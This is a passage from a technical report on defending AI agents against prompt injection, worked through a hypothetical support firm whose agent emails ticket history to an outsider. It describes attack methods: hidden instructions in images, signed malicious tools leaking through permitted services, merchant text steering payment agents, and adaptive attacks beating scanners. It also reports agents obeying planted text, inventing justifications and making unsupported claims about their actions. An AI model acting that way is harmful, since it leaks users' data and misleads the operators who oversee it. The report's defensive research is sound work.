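When attacks are rare, a defense can block far more legitimate runs than thefts. In the support firm's original figures, 14 in 10,000 queries ended in theft. If Agent-Sentry performed as it did on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it would cut those 14 thefts to about one but also block roughly 500 legitimate runs. That may be acceptable if an employee can approve a blocked email in a few seconds, but much less so in a service meant to run overnight without staff.

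### Signing a label when a tool decodes hidden text

Yocam and colleagues address the instruction hidden in a logo by keeping a list of tools that decode or extract content and labeling everything those tools return as untrusted. Under the usual rule, anything that depends on the decoded text is then untrusted too. They don't try to detect suspicious images, because attackers can keep finding new ways to hide text.

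A trusted layer of software between the agents and their tools creates the label and signs it with a secret key $k$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(p \,\|\, t \,\|\, \tau \,\|\, \pi \,\|\, \delta)$$

HMAC is a standard method for computing a short code from a message and a key. Here the message joins the decoded content $p$, the tool $t$, the label $\tau$, the origin $\pi$ and the list of inputs $\delta$. If an agent changes any of these, the code no longer matches, and the agent can't compute a matching one without the key.

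A signature shows that nobody has altered a label, but an agent under an attacker's influence could attach a genuine label taken from something else. In one test, such an agent read a harmless configuration file, received a valid trusted label for it, and presented that label when it tried to export secrets. The layer blocked the export because it keeps its own ledger of the untrusted material that has entered each agent's context, rather than relying on what the agent reports. When one agent passes a message to another through the layer, any untrusted mark goes with it. The firm's mail agent would need this kind of record.

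The researchers tested 24 hidden instructions, combining three ways of hiding text in an image with eight ways of disguising the wording.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Keyword scanner | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Pattern-matching scanner | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Plain labels, unsigned | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| Signed labels with the ledger | 0 of 24 (0%) |

The scanners failed when the instruction used innocent wording or unusual characters. Signing the labels helped only when a label passed through a compromised agent to a separate system that couldn't consult the ledger. A firm that runs all its agents within one system would therefore get most of the benefit from plain labels and a ledger.

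How often the mechanism would block legitimate work is uncertain because the researchers tried only three legitimate tasks. It allowed two and blocked a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. The researchers then added audited exceptions, which let a person or a policy approve a specific value and record the approval. All three tasks then went through, and an unauthorised attack from the same image still failed. Such exceptions would also let the support agent's email through, but someone has to decide when to grant them, and an employee who approves dozens a day may stop reading the requests.

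The protection also depends on the list of decoding tools. The attack succeeded when the researchers left a decoder off the list, and the mechanism blocked a legitimate action when they added a harmless tool. Under the rule as written, the outsider's ordinary forum comment would count as trusted because a web search doesn't decode anything, so a firm would have to combine the mechanism with ordinary labels for outside text.

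The largest assumption is that every tool call and every message between agents passes through the one trusted layer. If an agent paraphrases a decoded instruction and sends it by another route, the ledger has no record of it. A firm that writes its own client could send everything through such a layer, but it couldn't do so inside an assistant that comes with its ticket software or inside another company's MCP server. If the documentation server extracted text from an image before replying, the firm's client would receive plain text with no sign that it had been decoded, so the firm would have to label everything from that server as untrusted.

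### Where labels stop helping

The operator can't label text with its author if the intermediary never reported who wrote it. When a ticket system merges an employee's note with a customer's message, the operator's software has to treat the result as written by either the least trusted author or the most trusted one. If it assumes the least trusted, the employee's instructions lose their authority. If it assumes the most trusted, an outsider can gain some authority by opening a ticket. The ticket company could send the authors' names, perhaps with a signature, but the operator can't work them out from the text.

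A label also can't separate good text from bad within a single response. Yocam and colleagues label each tool result as a whole, so the correct fix and the planted instruction get the same label. Finer labels, like those that Zhang, Huang and Gu attach to every token, could distinguish the outsider's comment from the rest of the thread if the search service reported where each comment began. They still couldn't separate the fix from the planted instruction, because the outsider wrote both.

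False facts are the hardest case because they can do harm through an action the firm wants to allow. Labels wouldn't stop the agent from passing on a fake support address from the forum. The customer asked for help, the recipient is correct, and a rule that permits untrusted text in the body of an email lets the reply through. Sequeira and Iqbal exclude attacks that change only the agent's answer, and Yocam and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden instruction can distort a summary even when it can't trigger an action.

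The firm could close part of this gap by requiring every support address in a reply to come from its own records. It can't apply that rule to the explanation of how to fix the error, because its records didn't have one and the agent had to search the web for it.

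## What do allowlists, signatures and attestations prove?

The support firm's labels record which service delivered a piece of text, but the firm still has to decide how far to trust each service. It could approve certain domains, or connect only to MCP servers whose publishers sign their code. Most such checks show who delivered the text or that nobody altered it on the way, but they rarely show who wrote it, which the firm needs to know about the forum comment.

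The table lists credentials roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is approximate because some cover software and others cover data.

| Credential | What it proves | Who vouches for it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved domain | The address is on the operator's list | The operator | Who wrote the page, where it redirects, and who owns the domain now |
| Encrypted connection | The client reached the named domain, and nobody altered the data in transit | The authority that issued the domain's certificate | Whether the domain's owner is honest, and where the owner got the text |
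| Registry listing | The publisher controlled a certain account or domain | The registry | What the server does |
| Pinned version | The package is identical to the one the operator approved | The operator | What the review missed, and what code the package downloads later |
| Signed release | Someone with the publisher's key signed this exact package | The publisher | What the code does with the data it receives |
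| Signed response | The provider returned exactly this output for this request | The provider | Who wrote the text inside it, and whether it is true |

### Why an approved domain is weak evidence

Operators use domain allowlists to limit what an agent can read or where it can send data. An allowlist that limits reading can't separate the forum's good answers from the outsider's comment, because both are on the same domain. Approving only the documentation server's domain wouldn't solve the problem, because the manual there includes notes from users.

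An approved address can also redirect an agent to another site. OpenAI considered restricting its agents to well-known websites but, Stan Ventures reports, saw gaps in this approach because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Bing's redirect links, which Tenable used against ChatGPT, are an example. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, including any private data in them. A redirect can therefore do harm even if the agent reads nothing at the other end.

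*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested a permitted site that redirected requests to an attacker's server. Software that followed the redirects contacted that server. When the redirect was a type that resends the original content, the attacker also received 21 bytes of protected data. Nothing reached the attacker when the software refused to follow redirects.

A domain can also change owner while it stays on the list, as Salesforce's expired domain did in ForcedLeak.

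Allowlists are more useful for limiting where a tool can send data. Aun and colleagues used a model to generate 91 working malicious versions of a note-reading tool. An allowlist stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. The allowlist's 78 percent success rate depends on how many versions used each kind of destination, and an attacker who knew about the allowlist would choose a permitted one.

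### Encrypted connections and registry listings

When a client connects over TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, it checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the domain it asked for. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) points out that an attacker can get a valid certificate for their own domain. MCP can also use OAuth, a standard for granting access, to establish whether the user may use the server. Neither TLS nor OAuth shows whether the operator should let its agent use that server.

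TLS also protects only a single connection, so a gateway between the client and the provider can read and change everything that passes through it while the client still sees a secure connection. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to be compatible with official model providers. Nearly 46 percent of the endpoints tested failed a check of which model was answering.

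A listing in the official MCP Registry shows who controls a server's name. To publish under a name based on a GitHub account, the publisher must log in to that account, according to the registry's page on pkg.go.dev. For a name based on a domain, they must prove they control the domain. This prevents a stranger from publishing under a company's domain. But the creator of postmark-mcp, the package that secretly copied emails, could have met the GitHub requirement with their own account.

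The registry leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the code, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Some remote servers have no public package to scan. The registry was still in preview in mid-2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* warned that registry data might be reset.

### Attested Tool-Server Admission: a signed clearance

Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving it access to every tool they offered. The company built a system that adds two checks on top of MCP without changing the protocol's messages.

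The first check is of the server, which publishes a short signed document that identifies it and gives the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before calling a tool, the client fetches the document and checks the signature against a list of keys that the operator trusts. It also checks that the key hasn't expired, that its holder may vouch for that class of data, and that the class is high enough for the call. If the document names particular hosts, the server must be one of them. In the strict version of the software, any failure blocks the connection, while the open version only gives a warning.

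For the second check, the operator lists the tools that the agent may use on each server, and the client refuses all others, even if the server advertises them. If the operator allows the agent only to search messages and create drafts in Gmail, for example, an injected instruction to delete the mailbox would fail before the request left the client.

Metere had a small language model try to get past both checks. The client refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 forged documents the model produced. These results were almost certain in advance, because a tool name must match the list exactly and the model had no signing key, so they mainly show that the code works as intended. A smaller set of attacks exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted a valid document from the wrong host.

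By Metere's own account, the system does not inspect the content that crosses an approved connection, stop an approved server from misbehaving through its permitted tools, or detect changes to a tool after admission. In the support example, the outsider's note would still reach the agent even if the documentation server held a valid clearance and the manual search were on the list.

The clearance check also has a practical problem because it needs the server's cooperation. Metere reports that public MCP servers don't publish the documents it requires yet, so Enclawed relies on its own signed configuration when it connects to Google's. A firm could start using the list of permitted tools today without that cooperation.

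### What a pinned version leaves open

An operator that pins a package installs one exact version and accepts no other until someone approves it. This protects against a harmful update, such as the one to postmark-mcp, but it delays fixes. A firm that pinned Context7 at version 2.1.2 would have kept the Custom Rules flaw in that version.

The package may also download code while it runs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a server that loads its main functions from an outside address. The operator's copy of the package would still match the approved one, but the server's behaviour could change at any time. With a remote server, the operator can store a fingerprint of the tool descriptions, but not of the code behind them.

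Pinning also preserves whatever the original review missed, which may be a lot. Aun and colleagues wrote 52 signed releases containing disguised malicious code. An automated scan of the code flagged only one. A test that made three calls with decoy data flagged 28, but it missed many releases whose malicious code ran only at a particular moment or on a particular document.

### "Signed, Sealed, Leaked": a valid signature on a malicious tool

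A publisher signs a release with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the package is exactly what the publisher signed. The signature covers any malicious code in the package as well as the useful code. Aun and colleagues demonstrate this with a tool that extracts text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service.

In their example, the agent first gives the tool a salary sheet, which the outside service isn't allowed to see. Hidden code in the tool keeps a copy. Later the agent gives the tool an invoice, which the service is allowed to see, and the hidden code adds the salary sheet to the request. The signature is valid and the destination is permitted. An attacker benefits only if they control the service or can read what it receives, but the service gets the salary data either way.

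The researchers tested a tool of this kind against MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's software for limiting which files and destinations an MCP tool can reach. In its stronger configurations, MCPGuard blocked direct transfers to an unlisted server in every trial. The hidden code still leaked data through the permitted service in every trial under all seven configurations. MCPGuard worked as intended, since it controls where a tool sends data but doesn't check which data it sends.

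Aun and colleagues propose controlling what the tool can see. Their system keeps a clean running copy of the tool that never receives user data. For each call, it makes temporary copies, gives each one only the data its destination may see, and then discards them. The copy that contacts the text-extraction service gets the invoice but never the salary sheet, so the hidden code cannot steal the salary data. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

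They ran 51 attack cases three times each, for a total of 153 runs per setup.

| Setup | Runs with a detected disclosure |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, plus labels on tool replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, plus a fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Proposed system, but with one copy holding all the data | 9 (5.9%) |
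| Full proposed system | 0 (0%) |

The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, and their detector looked for marked data in several known encodings, so the zero can't be generalized to every possible attack. They also proved, under several assumptions, that a destination receives nothing it isn't cleared for, whatever the tool's code does.

- Each temporary copy can communicate only through a trusted program called the broker, and the clean copy contains no user data.
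- The operating system's core, the broker, the signature check and the operator's labels are all correct.
- The arguments of a tool call contain nothing secret, because the system treats them as public.
- Each reply from an outside service gets a label that covers everything the service was cleared to receive.

A separate feature that collects evidence against malicious tools also needs control over clocks and random numbers. The proof doesn't cover information that a tool leaks through the timing of its requests.

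The assumption about arguments would matter to the support firm, because an agent that writes a customer's name into a search query puts it in an argument, where the system doesn't protect it. The operator also can't make clean copies of a tool that runs on someone else's machine, such as the documentation server, so that tool gets only the cautious labels on its replies.

The guarantee doesn't cover prompt injection without hidden code. Aun and colleagues leave that to systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, and supply labels for them to use. The guarantee also doesn't cover a harmful request that carries no private data, such as a command to delete files. The attack in the outsider's comment can work without a malicious tool, because the firm's legitimate email tool can send the ticket history.

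### AEX: signing the steps between a request and an output

Guan's proposed system, AEX, extends the APIs for hosted language models so that providers sign what they return. The provider computes a hash of the request and another of the output. Each hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. The provider then signs the pair and adds the signature to its response.

Models often send their output in pieces, so AEX links the pieces in a chain. In simplified form,

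$$c_0 = H(r \,\|\, e), \qquad c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, h_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $r$ is the hash of the customer's request, $e$ is the hash of the request after any permitted rewriting, and $h_i$ is the hash of the $i$-th piece of output. The provider signs the last value in the chain. If someone changes, removes or reorders a piece, the customer's software computes a different last value and rejects the response.

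Honest gateways also change requests and outputs, for example by filling in default settings or removing personal details. With AEX, a gateway signs a receipt that gives the hashes of the data before and after its change. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the original to the final version, so the customer can tell a declared change from a secret one.

Guan lists what a valid AEX signature does not prove:

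- that the response is true
- that the provider used a particular version of the model
- that the provider added no hidden prompts, private retrieval or policy text
- that the customer can see every intermediate version of the output
- that a declared change was correct, reasonable or no larger than necessary.

The gap about private retrieval matters for search that runs on a model provider's servers, because a signed answer could be based on the outsider's forum comment without the signature showing that the model had read it. The last gap would have applied when ChatGPT's browsing model copied Tenable's instruction into a summary. A receipt would have shown that the browsing model produced the summary, but not that the summary did what an outsider wanted.

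A search provider could sign its results in a similar way. The firm could then prove which text it had received for a query, even if the outsider had since deleted the comment. That would help an investigation, but the comment would be part of the signed text.

AEX is still a prototype. Guan tested it on one computer with a simulated provider. Checking a response typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, so the delay from cryptography is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A customer would also have to trust whoever signs, because a dishonest provider can sign a false record of its own work.

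### Why a manipulated tool call still has a valid signature

Suppose the firm's client signs every tool call, and the agent obeys the outsider's comment. The mail service checks the signature and correctly finds that the request came from the firm's agent and that nobody changed it after it was signed. But the outsider influenced the model before the client signed the request, so the signature is valid even though the outsider chose the recipient.

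Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested this limit on agents that could delete files. The software rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned. Any correct signature check should do this, so the result is little evidence of how well the check would withstand a determined attacker. In 42 other trials, the agent already had a valid permit to delete files within a certain folder, and the hostile instruction asked for a deletion there. The deletion went through in 31 of these trials, even though the check was working correctly.

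Payments have the same problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires signed records, called mandates, of what the user wants, what is in the cart and how the user will pay. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) put misleading text in merchants' product descriptions and tested the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default.

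| What the merchant's text made the agent do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fetch another user's payment details | 90% |
| Build a cart that didn't match what the user was shown | 56% |
| Choose a more expensive product because of a claim about stock or the product's history | 73.3% |

The carts that didn't match their listings still had valid signatures. The agent fetches payment details before a cart exists, so no mandate covers that step. Louck and colleagues could block both attacks by tying each payment lookup to the user's session and comparing the cart with the listing. The attack involving a more expensive product created no mismatch, so their defence could only ask the user to confirm the extra spending.

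AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible", and AP2 relies on limits, such as a maximum price or a list of approved payees, to contain the damage. Louck and colleagues found that one of AP2's two sample agents set no such limits, so the signatures on its purchases would not show that they had stayed within any.

Some systems check both who sent an action and whether it matches the user's request. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) placed a two-sentence note on a web page that led a browser agent to give a third party access to the user's account. Without a defence, this worked in all 73 attack runs. Hossen then had the system record the account or address named in the user's task before the agent started, and had the service compare each request with that record. The agent still sent the harmful request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected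 every one. Legitimate requests went through whenever the task had named the account or address. The method depends on the service's cooperation and suits tasks in which the user can name the account or address in advance.

A signature can also record how closely a person was involved. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), one mark shows that an action falls within limits a person signed earlier, and another shows that a person approved that specific action. If the support agent's limits allowed emails to any registered customer, an injected instruction could make the agent send one customer's history to another, and the email would still get the first mark. The second mark would require an employee to sign the email, which helps if the employee reads it.

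In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) reports that a set of defences including signed tool calls cut the average attack success rate from 53.7 to 12.4 percent on 847 MCP scenarios. The defences also restricted which tools an agent could call and isolated the code it wrote, so the signatures may account for little of the improvement.

### What would a useful signed response contain?

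To help with the forum comment, a signed response would have to describe each passage separately. At a minimum, it would need:

- the account that wrote the passage, and whether it belongs to staff or to a member of the public
- the time of the last edit
- the source page and a hash of the original wording
- any extraction, translation or summary that changed the wording
- the query that the response answers, so that nobody can reuse an old response for a new one.

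The search company can't supply all of this by itself, because only the forum knows which account posted the comment. The forum would have to sign the author field, and the search company would have to pass on the signed field and sign its own changes. The forum would also need to sign each comment separately, because if it signed only the whole thread, the firm couldn't check a short extract without the rest.

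Parts of such a record exist in other settings. *MemLineage* (2026) gives every entry in an agent's memory a signed record with a writer field (the user, an agent, a tool or someone outside), a hash of its source and a list of earlier entries it came from. The signed labels that Yocam and colleagues attach to MCP tool results are similar, but they identify the tool that returned the content, not the person who wrote it.

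*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a standard for websites to declare where content came from, how it was derived and how much human oversight it had. C2PA, a similar open standard for images and other media, attaches a signed history to each file, but *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) notes that some operations strip the history out. A search service that converts pages to plain text could easily strip out a forum's signatures too.

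No search or business-software provider is known to offer a signed author field for each passage, although a smaller provider might. Anthropic documents no author field for its web search, and MCP has no standard one. Business software records author names, but they are unsigned and sometimes wrong.

If the forum did sign its comments, the firm could accept a fix from the software maker's staff account and be more suspicious of a comment from a week-old account. But the outsider could still open an account or steal a staff member's. Even a genuine staff account would have no authority to tell the firm's agent where to send a customer's ticket history.

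## What can the operator monitor, and what would each record show?

Search providers don't appear to supply signed author names, so the support firm has to investigate an attack mostly from its own records. If it runs its own client, it can create these records at seven points.

| Record | Attack it would reveal | Attack it would miss | Privacy and storage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries sent | Theft of data through a search or lookup | Theft by email | Small, but queries can contain customers' details |
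| Addresses returned | One page that turns up before several incidents | A planted comment on a page that looks harmless | Small; shows what customers ask about |
| Raw tool responses | The injected instruction, as the agent received it | Instructions in encrypted results or in tool descriptions | Large; includes tickets and emails |
| Hashes of tool descriptions | A server that rewrites its descriptions after approval, as Deadbugz did | A description that was hostile from the start; hostile text in replies | Almost none, but nobody can recover the text from a hash, so the firm should save the text too |
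| Assembled context | An old note in the agent's memory that carries an instruction | Text that a provider inserts on its own servers | The largest and most sensitive record |
| The model's tool calls | An email to an outside address; a password among a tool's inputs | Hidden actions by the tool's code; a false answer to the customer | Moderate; includes message bodies |
| Outgoing network traffic | A local tool that contacts an unknown server | Requests from a vendor's machines; data sent to a permitted destination | Moderate; reading the contents means decrypting the traffic |

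Queries are worth monitoring because they carry information out of the firm. An attacker could inject an instruction to look up a customer's name and account number on an outside server, and the server's owner would receive both even if the agent sent no email.

The assembled context is the most useful record for an investigator. Suppose a run has ten steps and the context averages 20,000 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes. Saving it in full at every step would take 800 kilobytes per run, or 8 gigabytes for 10,000 runs. Most of that is repeated text, so the operator could save each piece once and record which pieces each context contained.

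Privacy is the harder problem, because the log becomes a second copy of the customers' tickets, and anyone who breaks into it gets the data the outsider wanted. The firm could delete the full text after 90 days, but an instruction can stay in a database or an agent's memory for longer than that before it takes effect. The log also preserves the injected instruction, so a firm that uses a language model to analyse its logs exposes that model to the same attack.

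### From the email back to the comment

Suppose a customer complains that a stranger has quoted their support history. If the firm has kept all seven records and its search provider returns readable page text, an investigator could work backwards from the email.

1. The mail service's log shows a message from the agent's account to an unfamiliar address.
2. The record of tool calls contains a matching request, so the model chose the recipient. If the address had appeared only in the mail service's log, the investigator would suspect the email tool itself, as in the postmark-mcp case.
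3. The saved context for that request contains the ticket, a manual page and five search results. The outside address appears in only one of them, a forum thread.
4. The raw search response contains the whole comment, with the instruction, the page's address and the commenter's username.
5. The query record shows that the agent had searched for the customer's error message, so an ordinary support request brought the thread in.

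The investigator can then search the other saved responses for the same comment to find which other customers' runs included it. The record of tool calls shows in which of those runs the agent emailed the outsider.

The evidence of what happened outside the firm is much weaker. By the time the investigator opens the thread, the outsider may have deleted the comment, or the site may show a harmless version to browsers. The firm's saved copy may be the only one left, and without a signature from the forum or the search company, either could dispute it.

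If a repeated search doesn't return the thread, the agent may still have received it, because search engines change their rankings and can tailor results to a user's location or account.

If a model provider ran the search and encrypted the page text, the investigator would get stuck at the third step, unable to search the pages for the outside address. The provider may still have the text, but it decides how long to keep the text and whether to share it. Only the forum company can connect the username to an email address or an internet connection. A firm that uses an assistant built into its ticket software would have even fewer records, mainly the vendor's audit log.

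### What a log can't show

Even the complete log shows only that the comment was in the context when the model wrote the email. In their June 2026 survey of execution provenance, Wang and colleagues note that more detailed logging can't establish that something in the context caused an action. To establish that, an investigator has to change something and see whether the action changes too. They therefore recommend that operators keep ordinary step-by-step logs and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on a consistent procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim.

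The survey also distinguishes between links that software records directly, links that someone infers later and links that the agent reports about itself. The agent's own reports are the weakest evidence. The investigator could ask the agent why it sent the email, but *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model under an attacker's influence can invent a justification.

Three methods give better evidence: matching values, rerunning the agent with the suspect text changed, and locating the instruction within a document.

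### Matching values

The search for the outside address in step three is the simplest kind of matching. It works because the model has to copy an email address exactly, but this kind of matching fails when the model rewords what it read.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, a program that audits finished runs and also looks for looser matches. For each sensitive tool call, it compares the inputs with outside text that reached the agent earlier. It looks first for a unique marker that it had added to the text on arrival. If it doesn't find one, it measures how much wording the two share:

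$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(s,a)|}{\min(|s|,|a|)}$$

Here $s$ is the outside text, $a$ is an input to the call, and LCS is the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. An overlap of 0.15 is normally enough to count as a match. NeuroTaint then uses embeddings to compare the meanings of the two texts. It compares the whole document first and then parts of it, because one hostile paragraph barely affects the embedding of a long page.

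An outside text can also change which tool the agent uses without any of its content appearing in the call. So if NeuroTaint finds no match between the text and the call, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call had the text contained nothing relevant. The answer is a prediction, because NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent.

Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios, half of which involved outside text that influenced a sensitive call.

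| How the outside text reached the call | Scenarios | Found |
|---|---|---|
| The marker survived | 15 | 15 |
| Some of the wording survived | 45 | 45 |
| The meaning survived in new wording | 85 | 75 |
| One part of a long document survived | 15 | 15 |
| The text changed the decision but left no content in the call | 40 | 37 |

Repeated paraphrasing and delays in memory caused most of the 13 misses. NeuroTaint can save a text's origin with a memory note and restore it later. It found 28 of the 30 flows that crossed sessions or agents, but it raised 16 false alarms in the 200 other scenarios, mostly when the call covered the same topic as the outside text or used facts the model already knew.

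The agents in that test ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which is now old. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only about 55 percent of the intended flows. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before the sensitive call, leaving no flow to find. If so, the lower figure reflects the model's resistance to attack as well as NeuroTaint's ability to detect flows.

A match also doesn't mean theft, because outside text reaches an email even when the agent is only copying the correct fix from the forum into its reply. Cai and colleagues had a second model judge whether each flagged flow was unsafe. With Opus 4.6 as the judge, this check removed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows.

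### Rerunning the agent

The investigator could test the comment's effect more directly by restoring the saved context without the comment and checking whether the model still writes the email. This requires the same model version, which the provider may have retired. The test must also be repeated many times, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

If the model obeys the comment 2 percent of the time and each rerun is independent, the investigator would need about 150 reruns with the comment present for a 95 percent chance of seeing the theft. Removing the comment and seeing no theft in 20 reruns would prove little, because 20 reruns with the comment would probably show no theft either. But the 2 percent is an average, and the model may obey much more often in the situation that led to the theft, which would make the comparison easier.

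The firm might be able to run this test even if the search results are encrypted, because it could leave out one whole result at a time without reading any of them. This would work only if the provider accepted the altered conversation.

AttriGuard uses reruns to stop attacks as they happen. When the agent's model requests a tool call, AttriGuard pauses it and has another model rewrite the outside text to weaken any instructions in it. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says someone should send the report. AttriGuard then gives the agent's model the rewritten text and the same history of actions. If the agent's model requests the same call again, AttriGuard lets the original call through. If it requests the same tool with different inputs, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

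Rewriting the forum thread is better than deleting it here because the support agent needs the thread to find the fix. The agent should still answer the customer after reading the rewritten version, but it should be less likely to email the outsider.

He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four fixed types of attack, and none succeeded. They then let an automated attacker that knew how the defence worked make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 targets. It succeeded on four targets with Gemini 2.5 Flash and six with Llama 3.3. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no more successes.

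All the successful attacks got the agent to visit a particular website. Mentioning that the site had more information was enough, because visiting it seemed like a reasonable part of the user's task. The support firm has a similar weakness. If the outsider described the address as a diagnostics service that could help with the error, the model might send the ticket history there even after AttriGuard had rewritten the comment.

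He et al. also left out tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. ForcedLeak was close to such a task, because the employee had asked the agent to answer the sales lead's questions.

The protection made the agents about three times slower. On Gemini, the average task took 32 seconds instead of 11. Ordinary tasks mostly still worked, but Llama 3.3 completed roughly 20 percent fewer travel tasks, which needed long sequences of calls. *CausalArmor* (2026) tries to reduce such drawbacks by first estimating whether outside text influenced a call more than the user's request did, and running its compute-heavy steps only when it did. It reports attack success rates near zero on AgentDojo.

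### Locating the instruction within a document

If the investigator knows that a long thread is hostile but not which part, *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a three-step method for narrowing it down.

1. It splits the document into segments where the meaning changes.
2. A detector checks longer and longer stretches from the beginning until one looks contaminated. PromptLocate marks the last segment in that stretch, sets it aside and repeats the search until the rest looks clean.
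3. It checks the text after each marked segment for material that belongs with the instruction but doesn't fit the rest of the document.

A forum thread is already divided into comments, each with its own author. Jia and colleagues tested a similar case with reviews of 30 products, each with seven genuine reviews and three planted ones that shared a single instruction between them. When their detector checked reviews one at a time, it missed 32 percent of the planted reviews and wrongly flagged 44 percent of the genuine ones. PromptLocate missed 2 percent and wrongly flagged 1 percent, which is accurate enough for the firm to identify which username to report to the forum.

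PromptLocate's results varied more on AgentDojo, where it recovered between 73 and 96 percent of the words in the planted text, depending on the type of task. It also worked fairly well against eight attacks designed to defeat it. However, it runs only after a document has been identified as hostile by other means, which in the support example would be the customer's complaint and the outside address in the thread.

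PromptLocate finds an instruction but doesn't show that the agent acted on it. The investigator could use it to choose which passage to remove and then rerun the agent without that passage.

### What a signed receipt adds

Monitoring depends on accurate logs. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a proxy, a program that relays messages between the client and an MCP server. For each tool call, the proxy signs a receipt that records the tool's name, the inputs, the time, whether the call ran and succeeded, and a hash of the reply. The proxy keeps the signing key outside the agent's process, so a manipulated agent can't forge receipts. It adds each receipt to a log in which hashes link the entries, so the operator can detect later edits or reordering.

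In tests, the software rejected all 200 altered receipts. It also correctly classified 40 calls that had succeeded, failed, never run or ended in a crash.

If the firm's email tool ran behind this proxy, a receipt would prove that the tool received the outsider's address and reported success. It would not show why the agent chose that address, because the receipt would look the same if the customer had asked for a copy to go there. If the firm had kept a copy of the thread, it could use the hash in the search receipt to confirm that the copy matched what the search tool returned.

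A receipt also records only what the server reports. A hostile server can report success while doing something else, which Maxwell notes would produce a false receipt with a valid signature. A receipt for postmark-mcp would have left out the hidden recipient. The proxy works with servers on the operator's machine, so the third party's documentation server would need a local bridge. Calls that bypass the proxy get no receipt.

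Wang and colleagues found little evidence that the logging systems they surveyed protect records against later changes. Such protection matters most when the reader of a log doesn't trust whoever kept it. For example, a customer who suspects the firm of covering up a leak would gain little from receipts signed with the firm's own key.

Epistemic Guard also uses its receipts to check the agent's statements, such as a claim that it sent an email when the call failed. In 60 live tests, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound ones (38 percent). Maxwell accepts this rate because a false alarm only triggers one retry. False alarms would be a much bigger problem if an employee had to investigate each one.

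### Why most alarms are false

The firm would rather catch the comment before a customer complains, so it might scan every tool response for injected instructions. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains planted text, and the detector catches 95 percent of planted texts but wrongly flags 1 percent of clean responses. The number of false alarms for each true one is

$$\frac{0.01\times 9{,}999}{0.95\times 1}\approx 105$$

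If the agent reads 10,000 responses a day, employees would get about 100 alarms, and usually at most one would be real. Checking them at five minutes each would take more than eight hours. Catching every planted text would barely help, because there would still be 100 false alarms for each real one. To reduce that to one false alarm for each real one, the detector could flag only about one clean response in 10,500.

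The ratio of false to true alarms depends heavily on how common planted text is. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, about one in 124,000, the same detector would raise roughly 1,300 false alarms for each true one. During an attack on a popular query, planted text could be far more common, and many alarms would point to the same page. Grouping alarms by page would let an employee check each page once and easily notice a sudden cluster.

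False alarms also limit NeuroTaint's use for routine monitoring. It flagged 8 percent of the scenarios that had no such flow. If one run in 10,000 contained an attack, that rate would produce about 850 false alarms for each true one. The rate may be lower in ordinary runs, since many of those scenarios were deliberately difficult, but the tool is still better suited to investigating a known incident.

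### Limiting what leaves

A detector also has to recognise wording that the attacker can change. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash by He and colleagues, letting attackers adapt raised their success rate from 5 to 52 percent against PIGuard, a classifier that scans outside text, and from zero to 30 percent against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspected instructions. The researchers were comparing these defences with their own, but a large rise under adaptive attack fits Google's experience with Gemini.

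Limits on outgoing actions don't depend on the wording. They also don't require the software to know where a text came from, as blocking by origin label does. The firm could set several:

- The email tool sends messages only to the customer's registered address and holds anything else for an employee.
- The machine that runs the agent and its local tools can connect only to listed servers.
- A single email can include records from only one customer.
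- The interface that displays the agent's answers doesn't load images from outside addresses.

These limits also produce better alarms. Suppose the 10,000 responses from the earlier example lead to 20 legitimate emails to unfamiliar addresses, such as a customer's accountant. Holding every email to an unfamiliar address would create 20 false alarms instead of 100, and would catch the theft however the outsider worded the comment.

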